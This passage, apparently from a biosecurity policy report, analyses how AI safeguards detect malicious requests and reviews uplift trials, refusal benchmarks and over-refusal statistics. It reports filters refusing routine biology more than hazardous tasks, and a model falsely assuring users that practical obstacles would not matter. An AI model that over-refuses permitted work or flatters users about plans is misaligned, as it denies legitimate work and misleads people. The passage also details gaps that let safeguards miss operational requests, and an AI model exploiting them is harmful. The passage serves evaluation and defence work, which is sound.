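odds after the message = odds before × (share of malicious users who send it ÷ share of other users who send it)

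Suppose, for illustration, that one user in a million is malicious, and that one in ten malicious users asks for a hazardous technical detail, compared with one in 100,000 other users. Malicious users are then 10,000 times as likely to ask, so the request raises the odds that its sender is malicious from one in a million to about one in a hundred. Now suppose that one in ten malicious users also asks how long a delivery will take, compared with one in twenty other users. Malicious users are only twice as likely to ask this, so the odds rise to just two in a million, and even a perfect reading of the message would give almost no reason to suspect its sender.

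A stated harmful purpose is strong evidence of malice because very few people attach one to an innocent delivery question. If one in ten malicious users states such a purpose and one in a million other users does, perhaps as a joke or for a novel, then a malicious user is 100,000 times as likely to state one. Together with the delivery question, the statement raises the odds that the user is malicious to about one to five, assuming that the two pieces of evidence are independent. The model then has good grounds to refuse the delivery question, even though the question itself is still ordinary.

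Earlier messages can also reveal a user's purpose. A novice who needs help with both science and logistics may reveal it while asking about the science. An expert has fewer scientific questions to ask, so the conversation may contain less evidence of the same intent.

### Looking for 100 requests in 100 million

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false flags when its target is very rare. In another invented example, a service receives 100 million ordinary-looking requests, of which 100 are malicious. A detector catches 90% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. That gives 90 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in a thousand is correct.

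If the developer first uses evidence about accounts to narrow the pool to 100,000 requests that include the same 100 malicious ones, the identical detector gives 90 correct flags and about 100 false ones:

| Invented example | Requests | Malicious | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All traffic | 100,000,000 | 100 | 90 | about 100,000 | about 0.09% |
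| After narrowing by account evidence | 100,000 | 100 | 90 | about 100 | about 47% |

The detector is equally accurate in both rows. Blocking every flagged request would turn away about 1,100 innocent users for each malicious one in the first row, but only about one in the second, where a human reviewer could look at every case.

The false-alarm rate in the example is realistic for classifiers that look for hazardous science. Cunningham and colleagues set several of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of conversations in a public collection, and their final system flagged 0.05% of real traffic. That lower rate would still mean 50,000 false flags in the example. If the pool were not narrowed, the detector could wrongly flag only one in 1.1 million innocent requests before false flags outnumbered correct ones. A detector for purchasing or scheduling questions would probably do worse than one for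 science, because the text contains less information that separates harmful requests from innocent ones.

The second row is optimistic because it assumes that the account evidence misses none of the malicious requests. If the evidence missed half of them, the detector would catch only 45. The row also assumes that the innocent people left in the pool are as easy to clear as everyone else, although they are there because their accounts looked suspicious. If the detector wrongly flagged 1% of them, it would produce about 1,000 false flags and 90 correct ones. Gathering the account evidence also has drawbacks, including for privacy.

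A stronger classifier that reads the same messages would not narrow the pool in the same way. It helps when the text contains evidence that the weaker screen missed, as is often the case with science. When the evidence is not in the text, the reviewer needs new information, which a stronger model cannot provide.

### Measured errors in both directions

A refusal rate means little by itself, because a model that refuses everything would score perfectly on harmful requests. *RefusalBench* (2026), a benchmark of biological research prompts, makes this case and uses a measure called Youden's J:

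J = share of harmful requests refused − share of legitimate requests refused

A perfect safeguard scores 1, while one that refuses at random scores 0.

The biosecurity organisation SecureBio tests for both kinds of error with its BioTIER benchmark, which has 398 high-risk requests that a model should refuse and 144 benign ones that it should answer (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). In SecureBio's test of OpenAI's safeguards, GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the high-risk requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It allowed 95.3% of the benign requests, down from 99%.

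OpenAI's figures are higher. It judged 97% of Astra's responses to dual-use biology prompts safe, and 99.8% of its responses to severe prompts. OpenAI and SecureBio used different prompts, which could explain the gap, but they also define success differently. OpenAI counts a general answer as safe if it follows company policy, while SecureBio may count the same answer as a failure to refuse. OpenAI also found that, before any classifier was involved, Astra wrongly refused 2.2% of benign biology prompts, twice its predecessor's rate.

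*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on longer tasks. Fourteen specialists wrote 61 routine tasks based on published research and 46 fictional ones that conceal a biosecurity hazard, usually in an attached data file. The researchers ran 16 combinations of model and agent software three times on every task. The combinations refused 7% to 74% of the routine tasks and 1% to 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly all of them refused routine tasks more often than hazardous ones.

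Most refusals came from the providers' filters before the model had reasoned about the task. GPT-5.5's provider, for example, blocked 40% of routine tasks, while the model declined only 4%. Systems that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazardous ones (correlation 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues conclude that the filters mostly react to the wording of a request and seldom analyse the biology.

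These results don't show that filters generally hinder scientists more than attackers. The specialists chose routine tasks that often contain alarming vocabulary and hid the hazards in the other tasks, which makes the benchmark harder for filters than normal traffic. Wintermute and colleagues also stress that some routine tasks are dual-use and that a cautious developer might reasonably refuse them. Even so, 74% is a heavy burden on working biologists, particularly if the same system misses many hazards.

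LatchBio, the company behind part of the benchmark, tested six openly available classifiers on 73 of the tasks in a follow-up, *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*. The classifier that caught the most threats, 76% of them, also refused 55% of the legitimate work. Several of the six were general safety classifiers with no particular training in biology, and LatchBio tested them without the other safeguards that a commercial system would have.

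| Safeguard | Test | Harmful requests refused | Legitimate requests refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards | BioTIER | 66.2% | 1% | 0.65 |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards | BioTIER | 82.9% | 4.7% | 0.78 |
| Open classifier that caught the most threats | LatchBio | 76% | 55% | 0.21 |
| A more permissive open classifier | LatchBio | 9% | 12% | −0.03 |

The two tests use different tasks, so readers cannot use the table to rank OpenAI's safeguards against the open classifiers. The refusal rates also do not apply to all traffic, since most people never ask a sensitive question about biology. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards, which it had deliberately made cautious, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The company says that Fable 5.1 has fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, but that its safeguards are still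 more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5.

Wintermute and colleagues see some promise in letting models reason about a task before deciding whether to refuse it. When they asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge whether a task was acceptable, the models correctly refused between 14.5% and 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, compared with 13% when asked only to do the work. The gain is small, and it is preliminary because filters blocked so many runs that few decisions were left to study. In these tasks, a capable model could also find the hazard by analysing biological data. Questions about purchasing or scheduling usually come without such data, so being better at biology would not help a model judge them.

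## What AI help is worth to experts and to novices

If classifiers cannot reliably recognise operational requests, it matters how much the help they miss is worth. The worry about skilled actors assumes that operational work is the main obstacle for someone who already knows the science. Experts have less science left to learn, which makes this plausible, but a trained scientist may still lack the particular skill that a project needs.

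### What held back past programmes and plots

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), compares the large American and Soviet biological weapons programmes with smaller covert ones, including those of Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. She argues that, besides materials, equipment and published science, the programmes needed people with long hands-on experience and managers who kept those people together long enough to learn from one another. This was especially difficult in covert programmes, because secrecy limits who can talk to whom. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, cite her book and a 2018 US National Academies report when they call "specialized expertise and tacit technical knowledge" one of the most important historical barriers to biological weapons.

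Aum Shinrikyo fits the premise poorly. The cult had plenty of money, members with science degrees, and enough organisation to equip its own facilities, but its biological attacks failed. Its chemical attacks in 1994 and 1995 killed people, but far fewer than its leaders intended. Most accounts attribute these results to gaps in practical skill and erratic leadership, and much less to a shortage of supplies. A chatbot that was good at procurement would have helped the cult with work it could already do.

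Ouagrham-Gormley's findings also support the premise in part, because some of her explanation is organisational and coordination is a form of operational help. An AI model can draw up a timetable or divide up the work, but it cannot make colleagues who distrust each other share their results, or persuade an impatient leader to wait for them.

The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army laboratory carried out the 2001 letter attacks by himself, although a National Academies panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not settle the matter. If the FBI was right, the attacker was an insider whose job had already given him training, equipment and material, so he would have gained little from advice about science or procurement.

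Detection is harder to weigh as a cause of failure because it affects which cases anyone can study. If the police stop a plot early, nobody learns whether the plotters could have done the science. In the nuclear trafficking cases that Gupta and colleagues used, thieves usually failed to keep the material they had taken, so operational problems may well be the main cause of failure there. For biological weapons, the history points more towards problems with skill and organisation.

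Some of that history may be out of date. Anthropic argued in 2025 that cheaper DNA synthesis, standardised kits and easy access to common equipment were "making material acquisition less of a bottleneck" in biology. If so, a skilled biologist today has fewer procurement problems than one in the 1990s, and operational help with them is worth less. The same trend makes the remaining purchases look more like ordinary laboratory orders, so a safeguard would have more trouble picking out the harmful ones.

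### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Tacit knowledge is skill that people learn only by practice. Anthropic's examples are recognizing the subtle visual cues that a reaction is ready, and knowing the parts of a protocol that nobody writes down. The size of this barrier affects who gains from operational help. If it is high, written advice will not enable a novice to complete the laboratory stages, and help with logistics is mostly useful to people who already have the skill. If it is low, a model could give many novices the technical ability they need, and developers have good reason to focus refusals on dangerous science.

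In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that the need for tacit knowledge is a lower barrier than many safety assessments assume. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive, and past efforts to document how to produce viruses. From these examples they list the elements that make a technical project succeed, all of which they think a language model can put into words. They then held conversations with three models from 2024 and judged that the models gave accurate guidance for recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. In their view, assessments that rely on tacit knowledge for protection create a false sense of security.

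The Norwegian case is good evidence that the barrier can be overcome, but weak evidence of how often this happens, because people who try and fail seldom become case studies. Making an explosive also requires different skills from growing a virus. The conversations show that a model can give correct instructions, but nobody followed those instructions in a laboratory.

Laboratory experiments give Brent and McKelvey partial support. In 2024 Anthropic ran a pilot in which eight people attempted basic biology protocols, some with Claude and some with only the internet. The pilot found no uplift from Claude, but all eight did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a sign that tacit knowledge might be a smaller bottleneck than many had suggested, but acknowledged that the trial was tiny and the protocols fairly simple.

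Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, found something similar in a much larger trial. They had expected novices to struggle with growing cells, because scientists usually learn sterile technique and how to recognise healthy cells from a mentor. Yet 55.3% of the novices who had only the internet managed it. Far fewer novices than expected managed to assemble DNA, a task for which the AI models often suggested wrong sequences and reagents. A better model could correct those errors, because they were errors of explicit knowledge.

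Tacit knowledge therefore seems to be a weaker barrier for some tasks than scholars thought, but the whole workflow was still not easy. Chan and colleagues reviewed both the RAND argument and the laboratory trial in September 2026 and still concluded that tacit knowledge and physical execution are substantial barriers for novices.

### A two-stage example

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these disagreements affect the value of operational help. In this example, a project has one technical stage and one operational stage. The stages are assumed to be independent, as before, so the overall chance of success is the chance of completing the first multiplied by the chance of completing the second. A novice has a 0.02 chance of completing the technical stage and an expert has a 0.6 chance. Both have a 0.2 chance of completing the operational stage.

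| | Chance of success without help | Operational chance raised by 0.1 | Technical chance raised by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.02 × 0.2 = 0.004 | 0.02 × 0.3 = 0.006 | 0.12 × 0.2 = 0.024 |
| Expert | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 |

If a model raises the operational chance from 0.2 to 0.3, it adds 0.002 to the novice's overall chance of success and 0.06 to the expert's. The expert gains 30 times as much, even though both chances rise by half. Novices would account for more of the added risk only if they outnumbered experts by more than 30 to one. With 3,000 novices and 100 experts, the model would add six expected successes in each group.

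The ratio that matters is between non-specialists and specialists who would attempt such a project, and nobody has a reliable count of either. In the general population, non-specialists outnumber specialists by far more than 30 to one. Although the calculation cannot show which group is the greater danger, it does show that counting the people a model newly enables is not enough, because a small group can matter more if each member gains much more.

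The factor of 30 comes entirely from the technical stage, where the expert's chance is 30 times the novice's, so it stays the same whether the model raises the operational chance to 0.25 or 0.9. If better scientific assistance raised the novice's technical chance from 0.02 to 0.1, the factor would fall to six and novices would gain more from operational help. A developer that blocks technical help to novices therefore also limits what they can gain from logistical help, which is a point in favour of the existing safeguards.

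The last column of the table shows that the same improvement of 0.1 at the technical stage adds 0.02 for either person. That is ten times what the operational help adds for the novice, but only a third of what it adds for the expert. A given improvement is worth more at the stage where a person is weaker, so the premise amounts to claiming that skilled actors are worse at operations than at the science. The example assumes this by giving the expert a technical chance of 0.6. A team like Aum Shinrikyo's, with degrees but little relevant practice, might have had a technical chance well below its operational one, in which case it would have gained more from a good scientific adviser than from operational help.

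It is also unrealistic to assume that the expert and the novice have the same chance of succeeding at the operational tasks. An expert employed at a laboratory may already have suppliers and permits, but may also have colleagues who might notice something odd. Chan and colleagues expect lone actors to remain constrained by expertise and physical execution, while organised groups can pool their skills and turn information into operational capacity. A scientist who is bad at logistics could recruit someone good at it, at the risk of choosing an informant. An AI model might make that accomplice unnecessary, which could be its most valuable operational contribution.

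### OpenAI's 2024 trial of experts and students

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, published in January 2024, describes one of the few trials that reported results separately for skilled and less skilled people. The trial included 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Some participants in each group had GPT-4 and the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

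On a ten-point scale, access to GPT-4 raised average accuracy scores by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and average completeness scores by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. The experts' gains were about two to three and a half times as large as the students', but none of the gains was statistically significant, so chance could explain them.

OpenAI gave the experts, but not the students, a research-only version of GPT-4, which also makes the two groups harder to compare. If that version refused fewer requests, some of the experts' advantage came from the model and not from their expertise.

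The tasks covered several stages of creating a biological threat, so they may have included some operational work. But OpenAI graded the answers for accuracy and completeness without separating science from logistics, so we can't tell whether scientific or logistical help produced the gains. GPT-4 was also far weaker than the models of 2026. The trial is mainly of historical interest, as an early hint that experts might gain more than students. It found no significant effect overall, and RAND's red-team study from the same period found none on attack plans.

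### Novices working on a computer

In 2025, Zhang and colleagues tested newer models with 57 novices, whom they defined as people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten came from fields such as English, philosophy and political science, and answered written questions both with and without AI. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, and most did a single coding task, either with or without AI. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks and could compare answers from several models.

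In the headline result, novices with AI had 4.16 times the odds of answering correctly compared with novices without it, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 2.63. An odds ratio makes the effect look slightly larger here than a ratio of success rates would. The effect is still large when measured by success rates: after adjustment for differences between participants and questions, accuracy was about 5% without AI and just over 17% with it, or roughly three and a half times as high.

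Novices with AI outscored experts without AI on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had results from both groups. On a test of practical virology, for example, novices with AI scored 27.7%, compared with 22.2% for experts and 5.1% for novices without AI. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have closed some of the gap with more time. AI models working alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that many participants did not use the models well or did not trust correct answers.

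On one task, novices with AI did no better than those without. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the scientific paper that explained the main method, which removed the models' advantage in finding it. They also report errors in the task's instructions, so this explanation is tentative. If it is right, a good part of the uplift on other tasks came from finding and assembling published knowledge, which is also what the chatbots contributed in the GAO's tests.

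The eight sets of tasks were all biology problems, and none tested operational help such as planning a purchase, checking a regulation or coordinating other people. The fourfold improvement is therefore evidence only about technical help to novices. Even there, safeguards had little visible effect, as 89.6% of the participants with AI gave no indication of having trouble with them. Safeguards on the models of 2025 therefore did not reliably block help with the science, so their failures were not limited to logistics.

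Anthropic's trials from the same period came closer to operational work. Participants had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans on the main steps. People using Claude 4 models scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. Such a plan almost certainly involves some operational questions, but the published results give one overall score, so the improvement could have come entirely from better science.

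### Novices working in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues tested whether such gains carry over to physical work. Between June and August 2025, they gave 153 people access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of previous hands-on experience with the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without safety classifiers.

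The participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how a scientist produces a virus from its known genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three central tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

The other results were more favourable to AI. In the cell culture task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days earlier. The researchers also divided the work into 22 smaller steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled the tasks estimated that AI would make a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

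The trial cannot rule out a considerable effect on completing the whole sequence. Hong and colleagues planned it assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would finish, but so few people in either group did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. The models also dated from mid-2025, and their errors in designing DNA caused much of the difficulty, so the results probably understate how much current models can help a novice.

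Hong and colleagues left out almost all operational work. They excluded acquiring materials and setting up a laboratory, and they blocked email and messaging, so participants had no one to coordinate with. Participants did have to choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, but that is a technical decision, and nobody had to find a seller, pay, or explain to a supplier what the materials were for. Those with AI submitted their first requests sooner, but requested the correct materials at about the same rate as those without it.

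About one novice in 17 finished the central tasks, even though they had a free laboratory and the materials on hand, and the researchers had simplified some of the tasks. The two-stage example's invented 0.02 chance of technical success for a novice doing everything unaided is therefore not absurdly low. With a chance that small, better logistics can add very little to a novice's overall chance of success.

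The trial provides only limited evidence about people with more training. Hong and colleagues, like Chan and colleagues, think that trained people are better at questioning a model and judging its answers, which would explain why models that do well on expert-written tests helped novices so little in the lab. Among the trial's participants, previous biology experience made no clear difference to how much AI helped with cell culture. But all of them were close to beginners, so this does not show that a trained virologist would gain as little.

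### Expert trials in the 2026 system cards

Evidence about experts comes mostly from written exercises and expert opinion, much of it in system cards, the documents that developers publish about a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic ran two controlled trials for Claude Mythos Preview, whose card appeared in April 2026. Participants wrote a virology protocol in one and planned a catastrophic biological scenario in the other. In the virology trial, biologists with doctorates who used the model earned 64% of the available marks on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet.

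According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of the card, participants using Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors in their protocols, compared with 6.6 for those using the older Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for those using its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 is unlikely to be worse at biology than Opus 4.5, so differences of about one error are probably noise. Every protocol had critical gaps. In the catastrophic-scenario trial, the graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed.

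The virology trial did not test operational help, because a virology protocol is purely technical. The scenario trial probably did, since a plan for a catastrophe has to cover more than laboratory work. But its published result is for whole plans, which could have failed for scientific reasons, operational reasons or both.

SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says that the OpenAI model gave experts meaningful uplift on dual-use tasks, although they still had to contribute themselves. The testers were SecureBio staff who specialize in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics, so they were judging scientific help. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 (June 2026) concludes more broadly that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced threat actors, who usually have trained staff.

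The most direct evidence about operational help to experts is in Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026). Specialists in fields including chemical and biological defence, virology and biosecurity used a version of the model without safeguards to develop hypothetical catastrophic scenarios. They described it as very strong at "scenario selection, operational tradecraft, and logistics", and as a very reliable partner for reviewing scientific literature.

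The experts were less impressed with the model's overall value. On a scale from 0 to 4, the biology experts gave it a median score of 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two of the three chemistry experts thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it 0. No expert gave it the top score, which is for rare insights like those a world-leading expert might offer.

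These two findings have several possible explanations. Operational help may be easy for a model to provide but only moderately valuable to an expert. Or it may be worth more than the scores suggest, because the scale mostly rewards specialist knowledge. The model may also have been very good at logistics that the experts could have handled themselves. Anthropic reports no control group for these sessions, so praise for the model's performance doesn't show how much uplift it provided.

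Anthropic's testers also found that the model tended to start with optimistic plans, assure users that practical obstacles would not be a problem, and revise the plans only when challenged. Users who knew enough to object caught more of its mistakes. In a separate exercise, scientists and engineers on Anthropic's fellowship programme tried to design a harmful agent, and graders found their plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the laboratory protocols and the "operational considerations". The experts had praised the model's operational ability at a high level, but it may be much weaker on the details, where users without logistics experience would be least able to correct it.

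If so, operational help has the same drawback for a scientist that technical help has for a novice. A virologist can spot a bad protocol but, as a beginner in that part of the project, may accept a bad delivery plan. This is a reason to doubt the two-stage example's assumption that a model raises everyone's chance of operational success equally.

Anthropic also ran a defensive exercise in which five teams, each pairing a biologist with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. The two teams whose biologists specialised in plant disease scored slightly higher overall than the other three, but graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This is evidence that AI helps trained people work in a neighbouring field, which suggests that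 skilled actors still have plenty of use for technical help.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a LessWrong critique, objects that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people and that Anthropic disclosed no outside assessment of the model's chemical and biological risks. The reviewers still agree with Anthropic that the model probably cannot replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new weapon. In setting that threshold, Anthropic assumes that scarce expertise is the main barrier even for a well-resourced team. This may be right for new weapons, which have no working method to follow, but a skilled person making a known weapon has less science to work out. Neither Anthropic's expert sessions nor SecureBio's compared the operational results such a person would get with and without a model.

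## Studies that score planning separately from science

To measure what a model adds to the operational part of a plan, researchers need graders who score that part separately from the science. Gupta and colleagues did this in the July 2026 Amazon and Nemesys Insights study. They recruited only non-experts, but some of their results are also relevant to skilled actors because they kept the two scores separate.

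### How the Amazon study worked

The researchers invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable "red teams", their term for participants who played an attacker and wrote a plan. The study covered all four CBRN domains and tested a model that was not yet public. Each domain had three groups of 35 to 49 participants. The crossover group planned with a search engine on the first day and revised the same plans with the model on a second day. The control group planned with a search engine and did not return for a second day. The treatment group had the model from the start. The first day lasted six hours and the second four.

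At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan, and another grader joined if their scores were far apart. The graders did not know which plans came from people with the model, and staff had removed any phrases that would have revealed this. The panels had 46 technical and 32 operational places, but the study reports only 67 experts in all, presumably because the radiological and nuclear panels largely shared their members.

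The researchers told the technical graders to judge each stage as if every earlier stage had succeeded, so a plan with hopeless production methods could still score well at a later stage. At the end, both panels also had to estimate the chance that the whole plan would work, taking every weakness into account.

### Creating a plan and improving one

Gupta and colleagues measured two kinds of uplift. Generative uplift is the help a model gives to someone writing a plan from scratch, and revisionist uplift is the help it gives to someone improving an existing plan:

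generative uplift = average score of plans written with the model − average score of plans written with a search engine

revisionist uplift = average score of plans after revision with the model − average score of the same plans before it

The researchers called an effect material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, which is one point on a 0-to-10 scale or ten percentage points for an estimated probability. The same measure had to pass in both comparisons. Because the study tested many measures at once, they also applied a statistical correction that requires stronger evidence.

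These conditions protect against false alarms, but they make it hard to detect help that only improves existing plans. If a model raised the operational scores of revised plans by 15 percentage points but did nothing for people starting from scratch, the rule would not count that as material uplift, however strong the evidence. A developer concerned about novices might accept this because novices usually have no plan to revise, but skilled actors may well have one.

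### Where the two panels disagreed

Only the radiological domain met the rule. Gupta and colleagues describe its result as "slightly above" the threshold in a table comparing their study with others. The gain there was mainly technical and was clearest when people wrote plans from scratch. The biological and nuclear domains showed no material uplift.

In the chemical domain, operational scores improved when participants revised their plans with the model, but technical scores did not. Gupta and colleagues say this gain "approached the material threshold", meaning it came close but did not reach it. They conclude that a model's effects on science and on operations often differ and need separate analysis.

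The chemical result is more striking because experts rated the model's scientific instruction as at least equal to that of an experienced teacher with a doctorate in 69% of the chemical cases they assessed. This was the highest share of any domain; the lowest was 19%, in biology. Yet the chemical plans were not technically better than those of people with a search engine. Good scientific answers evidently do not guarantee uplift, perhaps because the participants could not use them or could find enough elsewhere. The study did not rate operational advice in the same way. Its automated count of instructive conversations also required scientific vocabulary, so it would have missed a conversation purely about logistics.

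The panels' estimates for whole plans show a similar split. The table gives the average estimated chance that a plan would deliver the weapon or, in the nuclear domain, the material. All of these plans had the model's help, either from the start or during revision.

| Domain | Technical panel, from scratch | Technical panel, revised | Operational panel, from scratch | Operational panel, revised |
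|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 12% | 11% | 17% | 28% |
| Biological | 7% | 7% | 21% | 29% |
| Radiological | 28% | 17% | 21% | 28% |
| Nuclear | 8% | 9% | 14% | 14% |

In three of the four domains, the operational panel thought revised plans were more likely to work than plans written from scratch with the model. The technical panel saw no such advantage, and in the radiological domain it preferred the plans written from scratch. These differences don't measure uplift, because the table has no plans written without the model and the two sets of plans came from different people.

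The estimates in the biological row also varied widely depending on who made them. Operational experts gave the revised plans a 29% chance, while technical experts gave the same plans 7%. The operational experts may have missed scientific mistakes that the technical experts noticed. If the technical experts were right, the science held these plans back, and better logistics would have helped the people who wrote them very little.

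The revision results are hard to interpret because nobody revised a plan without the model. The crossover group had four more hours than everyone else and a second look at its own work, so some of its improvement may have had nothing to do with AI. That could even explain why the chemical plans improved operationally but not technically. Someone who knows little chemistry can reread a plan and fix an impossible timetable, but is unlikely to notice a bad reaction step. Requiring an effect to appear in both comparisons is a sensible safeguard, because people who started from scratch with the model had no extra time.

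Amazon responded to the radiological finding before wider release by adding training examples aimed at the problem and updating its content moderation. In a retest, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) probably describes the same experiment, though it counts nearly 800 participants. According to that paper, Amazon enriched its safety filters and increased monitoring "for relevant topics", a content-based remedy that suits a technical problem. Gupta and colleagues gave high priority to follow-up work on the radiological gain and low to medium priority to follow-up work on the chemical gain in operational scores. That ordering follows from their rule, but it left the chemical gain, the result most relevant to operational help, with a recommendation for further study and no reported fix of its own.

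### Why revising a plan resembles a skilled actor's position

Someone who already knows the science would probably bring a partly finished plan to a model and ask for help with the rest. The crossover participants were in a similar position on their second day. They had committed to an approach, knew where they had got stuck, and could ask the model specific questions.

The operational scores may carry over to scientists better than the technical scores do. Gupta and colleagues limited how much science their participants could have studied, but not how much experience they could have with purchasing or logistics. A chemist who has never organised a delivery may be about as inexperienced in logistics as a history student. If so, a model that improves the history student's logistics might also improve the chemist's, and the chemist has a much better chance of completing the other stages.

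The results would probably not carry over exactly to experts. The effect could be smaller, because the participants' weak plans were easy to improve and a scientist might begin with better logistics as well as better science. It could also be larger, if experts ask more precise questions. The study provides no evidence either way, since it excluded anyone with more than partial training. In at least one domain, the generative and revisionist comparisons showed significant changes in opposite directions, so a model that helps with one kind of planning can make the other worse.

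No one carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' predictions. Gupta and colleagues regard this as an unavoidable limit of such research. It may especially distort operational scores, because a procurement plan can look convincing on paper but fail as soon as a supplier asks an unexpected question. Because of the time limit, the researchers also told technical graders not to penalise short notes if they were fairly sure that the writer could have added more detail with more time, which gives the writer credit for knowledge that the plan does not show.

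Repeating the study with trained scientists would help, provided that one group revised its plans without the model. The technical panel could then check that participants were competent at the science, and the operational panel could measure how much the model improved the rest of their plans. Finding enough participants would be difficult, but they would not have to be weapons specialists, because ordinary chemists and biologists have the relevant scientific training and many have little experience of logistics.

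### RAND's study of models from 2023

An earlier study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), graded the two parts of a plan separately. In this RAND experiment, 15 small teams, called cells, each had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan for a biological attack. The main comparison used 12 cells of three people. Four had only the internet, and eight also had one of two language models from summer 2023.

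Four experts in biology and four in security scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. The researchers combined the two scores into one for viability:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

Multiplying the scores penalises a lopsided plan. One cell with a model scored 4.5 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, giving it a viability of about 2.4, where an ordinary average would give 2.9. According to Mouton and colleagues, this cell got the biology wrong and then put its effort into operations. A model user can therefore end up with a better-organised plan that is less likely to work.

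| Average score out of 9 | Internet only | Internet and a model | p-value of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological feasibility | 4.13 | 3.38 | 0.37 |
| Operational feasibility | 3.06 | 3.38 | 0.41 |
| Viability | 3.52 | 3.30 | 0.64 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the model had no effect. Researchers usually look for one below 0.05, and none of these is close. Mouton and colleagues concluded that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of the time, and no plan in the study was rated satisfactory.

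The table is only weak evidence of the pattern in Amazon's later chemical result, although its operational scores rose slightly while the biological ones fell. The rise came entirely from one of the two models, and Mouton and colleagues thought it could be random variation. Their experiment could reliably detect only a difference in viability of about one point or more, and they estimated that it would have needed ten times as many cells to detect the 0.22 points they observed. The models are also long obsolete. By the end of 2025, two other RAND authors, Brent and McKelvey, were arguing that newer models did increase the risk and that inadequate benchmarks partly obscured this.

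The three remaining cells give limited evidence of how people's backgrounds affect their plans. Two consisted of people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Although both had a model, their plans ranked last and third from last of the 15 for viability. They scored no higher on operations, where their experience should have helped, than the internet-only cell with the same scenario. The third cell was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations, and it wrote the highest-scoring plan.

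Mouton and colleagues attributed that cell's success mainly to careful reading of academic papers, not to the model. Its score is also not quite comparable with the others, because only four experts graded its plan, and the plan didn't go through the discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. The researchers concluded that a team's composition probably mattered more than whether it had a model. But they could not measure how uplift varied with background, because all three of these cells had a model and there were no matching cells without one.

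The main cells were closer to skilled actors than Amazon's participants were, as each was meant to include at least one person with relevant biology experience. Cell members said in interviews that one of the two models refused many detailed questions, mostly about biology but also about some operational tasks, so refusals already extended beyond science in 2023.

### A benchmark that includes operational tasks

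Human trials are slow and expensive, so AI developers also use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks they can give to every new model. The Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework is an attempt to include operational tasks in a benchmark. Nemesys Insights and another consultancy, Frontier Design Group, developed it. Several people on the project also worked on the Amazon study, so the two projects are not independent evidence that operational help matters.

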